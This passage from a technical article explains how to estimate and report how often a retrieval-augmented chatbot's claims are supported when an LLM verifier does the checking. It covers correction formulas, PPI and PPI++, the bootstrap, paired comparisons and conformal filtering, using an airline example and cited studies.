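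Counting every flag as an error would put the support rate at 87% in the first case. The formula recovers the true 95%, but it doesn't identify which 35 of the 130 flags are correct. People would have to read all 130 flagged claims to find them, and they would still miss the 15 unsupported claims that the verifier approved.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The correction has a cost in precision, because the airline has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

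[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* claims. *Se* and *Sp* are the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m*₁ claims that humans labeled supported and *m*₀ that they labeled unsupported. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels to measure how far the verifier's average is from the human average on the labelled claims, then shifts the verifier's score on the other claims by that amount. Suppose people find support for 90% of 200 labelled claims and the verifier approves 84% of the same 200. The verifier is six points too low, so if it approves 87% of another 1,000 claims, PPI estimates that 93% of them are supported.

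A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adds only part of what the verifier suggests:

estimate = human rate on labelled claims + λ × (verifier's rate on the other claims − verifier's rate on labelled claims)

With λ = 0, the verifier has no effect on the estimate, and with λ = 1 the result is plain PPI. The software sets λ to the value that minimizes the estimate's variance. This value depends on how well the verifier tracks the human labels. With λ = 1/3, the estimate in the example would be 91%.

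Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any method can without further assumptions. Their formulas and Lee and colleagues' give these margins for a true support rate of 90%, 1,000 claims checked by the verifier with 0.90 and 0.70, and 200 other claims that people label at random:

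| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84% | ±2.3 points |
| Correction formula | 90% | ±8.3 points |
| PPI | 90% | ±5.2 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 90% | ±3.7 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error, but the true value falls outside it. The correction formula and plain PPI are both less precise than averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the verifier. PPI++ is more precise than that average, but only by half a point.

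The corrected score can beat human labels alone if the verifier is accurate enough. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited verdicts, both must exceed about 85% if half of the claims are supported, and about 93% if 90% of the claims are supported. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

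Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, found a similarly small gain in a system that an investment fund's staff already used to ask questions about the files of companies the fund might buy. The researchers asked it 121 questions about 300 documents from one company, asking each question 20 times. People checked a sample of the sentences in the answers against the cited sources, and GPT-4o checked all of them.

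On finance questions, 140 human labels and 3,985 GPT-4o labels together gave an estimate as precise as about 156 human labels would have given alone. On IT questions, GPT-4o's 3,799 labels added the equivalent of less than one human label. GPT-4o agreed with people on 79% of the finance sentences and 80% of the IT sentences, when chance alone would have given 67% and 73%. In a simulation, 93% agreement made the finance labels worth 375 human ones. Judges have improved since GPT-4o, and a current one may reach that level, but the airline has to measure its own judge's agreement with people to find out.

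### When the labels come from other data

PPI and PPI++ require the labelled claims to be a random sample of the material being evaluated. Suppose the airline reuses labels from last year's system, which had a support rate of 70%. The verifier, with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70, approved 72% of those claims, two points more than the human labels did. PPI therefore subtracts two points from the new system's raw score of 84% and gives 82%, although the true rate is 90%. PPI++ would do worse, at about 76%, because its estimate stays closer to last year's human average.

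The correction formula still gives 90%, since it uses only the two error rates, which haven't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the labelled and new data had different shares of correct items. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same advantage, even though it proposes a rival method. When the labelled data had the wrong share of correct items, that method was off by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the formula was off by less than 0.007 on average.

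The formula still works when the proportion of supported claims changes, provided the verifier's error rates stay the same. This is a strong assumption, because error rates can depend on how a system writes. For example, verifiers tend to reject heavy paraphrases, so if a new system paraphrases more, the verifier's sensitivity will be lower than the estimate from the old labels.

### When the verifier treats two systems differently

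Using error rates measured on one system to correct another's score is most dangerous when comparing the two. If the airline had measured the verifier only on its first system and used 0.90 and 0.70 for both systems, it would have corrected both scores to 90% and missed the eight-point difference.

It can also get the order wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer exam questions with known answers, and had LLM judges mark them. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

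| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the comparison much worse than no correction, and its interval does not reflect the error. PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval also excludes the true difference.

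The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them with its uncertainty. This would have warned the evaluator in biology but not in mathematics. There, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the formula with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

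These were judgements of correctness, not of support, but Godbole and Jia found the same weakness with support labels. They took answers and summaries by six systems from RAGTruth and tried to correct the error rates that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B reported. They used the human labels for one system to set the correction and tested it on the other five. Averaged over the choice of system, the estimates were off by this many percentage points:

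| Material | No correction | Correction from error rates | Cut-off tuned to match the human error rate | Cut-off tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction from error rates, which is the formula above applied to unsupported claims, helped on only one of the four sets. It did worst when Godbole and Jia measured the verifier on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system with the fewest errors. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the average error rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo made too few unsupported claims for anyone to estimate the verifier's specificity, so Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the best system.

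Moving the verifier's cut-off worked much better. The cut-off for counting an answer as supported was moved from 0.5 to the score at which the verifier's error rate came closest to the human one, so that its two kinds of mistake cancelled out. They may not cancel at a different support rate, so this method should work less well on a system that is much better or worse than the one used for tuning. It also needs a verifier that returns a numerical score, which many LLM judges don't. Tuning the cut-off for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on every set, so a cut-off that classifies well can still give a poor estimate of the support rate.

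The airline's safest course is to label a random sample of answers from each system it compares and use PPI++. If it can afford labels for only one system, it should present the comparison as tentative.

### Claims from the same answer

All the margins so far treat claims as independent, although claims from the same answer often share errors. A standard rule from survey sampling shows how much this matters. If each answer has *k* claims and the correlation between the verdicts within an answer is *r*, then

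effective number of claims = number of claims / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If 200 answers contain five claims each, and claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 claims carry as much information as about 455 independent ones. The margin of error is then about one and a half times as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent claims. Martinon and colleagues' 3,985 finance sentences came from repeated answers to 63 questions, so they probably contain far less information than their number suggests.

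The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can take this into account without a value for *r*. Khan and Bhuyan used it because a single question in their citation test produced up to seven claims. The airline could apply it to a corrected score as follows:

1. From the 200 test questions, draw 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
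2. Take every claim from each drawn question, along with any human labels for those claims.
3. If the human labels come from a separate set of questions, resample those questions in the same way.
4. Recalculate the verifier's error rates, or the PPI++ estimate, and the final score.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

The interval accounts for chance in which questions and labels were sampled, but not for wrong labels or for questions that differ from those passengers ask.

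### Comparing two systems on the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, the airline should compare them question by question, so that hard questions don't blur the difference. Suppose 500 answers from each system get these verdicts under the strict answer score:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 380 | 20 |
| A fails | 40 | 60 |

A scores 80% and B scores 84%. The systems differ on only 60 questions, and B wins 40 of them. If the airline compares the answers question by question, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points. If it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval runs from −0.8 to +8.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance. To keep each pair of answers together in a bootstrap, the evaluator draws a question and takes both systems' answers to it. Pairing doesn't remove verifier errors, so each system still needs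 its own human labels.

Testing several systems makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Khan and Bhuyan compared three agents with the same baseline and used Holm's correction. With three comparisons and the usual 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that doesn't meet its threshold.

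### How many labels are enough

If the true support rate is 90%, human labels on about 140 randomly chosen claims give a margin of error of ±5 points, and labels on about 860 give ±2. These figures assume the claims are independent, so each labeled claim should come from a different answer. Choosing one random claim per answer estimates the support rate averaged over answers, because every answer then counts equally.

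Measuring the verifier's specificity takes more work, because specificity depends only on the unsupported claims. A random sample of 200 claims might contain only 20 unsupported ones, and a specificity of 70% would then have a margin of about ±20 points. With 100 unsupported claims, the margin is about ±9 points. The airline can find more unsupported claims by sampling extra claims that the verifier rejected, as long as it then weights the results to account for the extra sampling.

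Comparing systems takes the most data. With about 500 questions per dataset, Khan and Bhuyan could usually detect a difference of seven points. Halving the detectable difference takes about four times as many questions, so detecting 3.5 points would take around 2,000. A three-point improvement measured on 100 questions is probably noise.

### Conformal filtering

The methods so far estimate how often a system makes unsupported claims. Conformal filtering tries to limit how often passengers see them, by deleting doubtful claims until a chosen error rate should hold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure, which for the airline would be:

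1. Collect answers to some calibration questions, split them into claims and label each claim.
2. Have a verifier give each claim a score.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off above which every claim is supported. If the 60 days score 0.95, the original card 0.90 and the unsupported seven-day rule 0.40, the cut-off is 0.40.
4. Sort the cut-offs of all *n* answers from lowest to highest. For an error rate of α, take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th.
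5. In every new answer, delete all claims that don't score above that cut-off.

At least 90% of new answers should then contain no unsupported claim. The guarantee holds even with a poor verifier, but the cut-off will be higher and the filter will delete more claims. It assumes that the labels are right and that new questions resemble the calibration questions. It is also an average over all questions, so the filter could do well on simple questions and still fail often on those where D1 and D2 conflict.

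An answer with no claims left counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much this can matter. They filtered answers by Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini to three sets of questions, using a system that searches up to three times per question. With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers were fully supported, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But only 9.7% to 51.4% of the answers still contained anything, and the filter had kept just 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims. The worst case was GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

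| Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with any claim left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |

Raising the target left most of the answers empty and hardly improved the rest. The same model did much better on trivia questions, where 48.4% of its answers kept some content at the 95% target, and 95.1% of those were fully supported.

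Two features of the experiment probably made the losses larger. The score measured how similar a claim was to a relevant document, and "You have 90 days" is very similar to a document that gives 60. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 questions at a time. At a 95% target, the formula then picks position 30 of 30, so a single bad answer sets the cut-off. With a real verifier and a few hundred calibration questions, the method should delete less. The same model also wrote the answers and produced the labels, so "fully supported" means supported according to that model's labels.

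Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search queries, and also found that high targets often left answers with little or no content. The guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the calibration data or the researchers added distracting material. They recommend reporting the share of answers that aren't empty, the share of those that are fully correct, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. Small entailment models scored claims at least as well as LLM judges, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

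Jenkins and Cardei use conformal calibration to choose evidence instead of deleting claims. Their method returns a set of passages that should include at least one that really supports the claim, if the search found any. On a different dataset, its success rate across claims fell up to 12.7 percentage points short of the target. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the choice of passages, so the verdict on the claim can still be wrong.

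### What a reported score should state

Fiedler's checklist for LLM judges covers the correction and its uncertainty. For a support score, a reader also needs to know what the evaluator counted. A report should state:

- the rule for support, and whether the verifier compared claims with the retrieved passages or the whole corpus
- the number and kinds of test questions, including how many the corpus can't answer
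- the formula (pooled, averaged or strict), the treatment of refusals, the average number of claims per answer and the coverage
- the splitter and verifier, with model versions and prompts, and whether developers used the same verifier to build or tune the system
- the raw score and the corrected score, with the name of the correction method
- the number of human labels, which system and data they came from, how the evaluator sampled them and how often the labellers agreed
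- the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, separately for each system
- a 95% interval for the score, and whether the evaluator resampled claims or whole questions
- for a comparison, the difference on the same questions with its own interval, and how many systems the evaluator compared
- for a filtered system, the target error rate, the share of claims kept, the share of answers with any claim left and how many of those are fully supported
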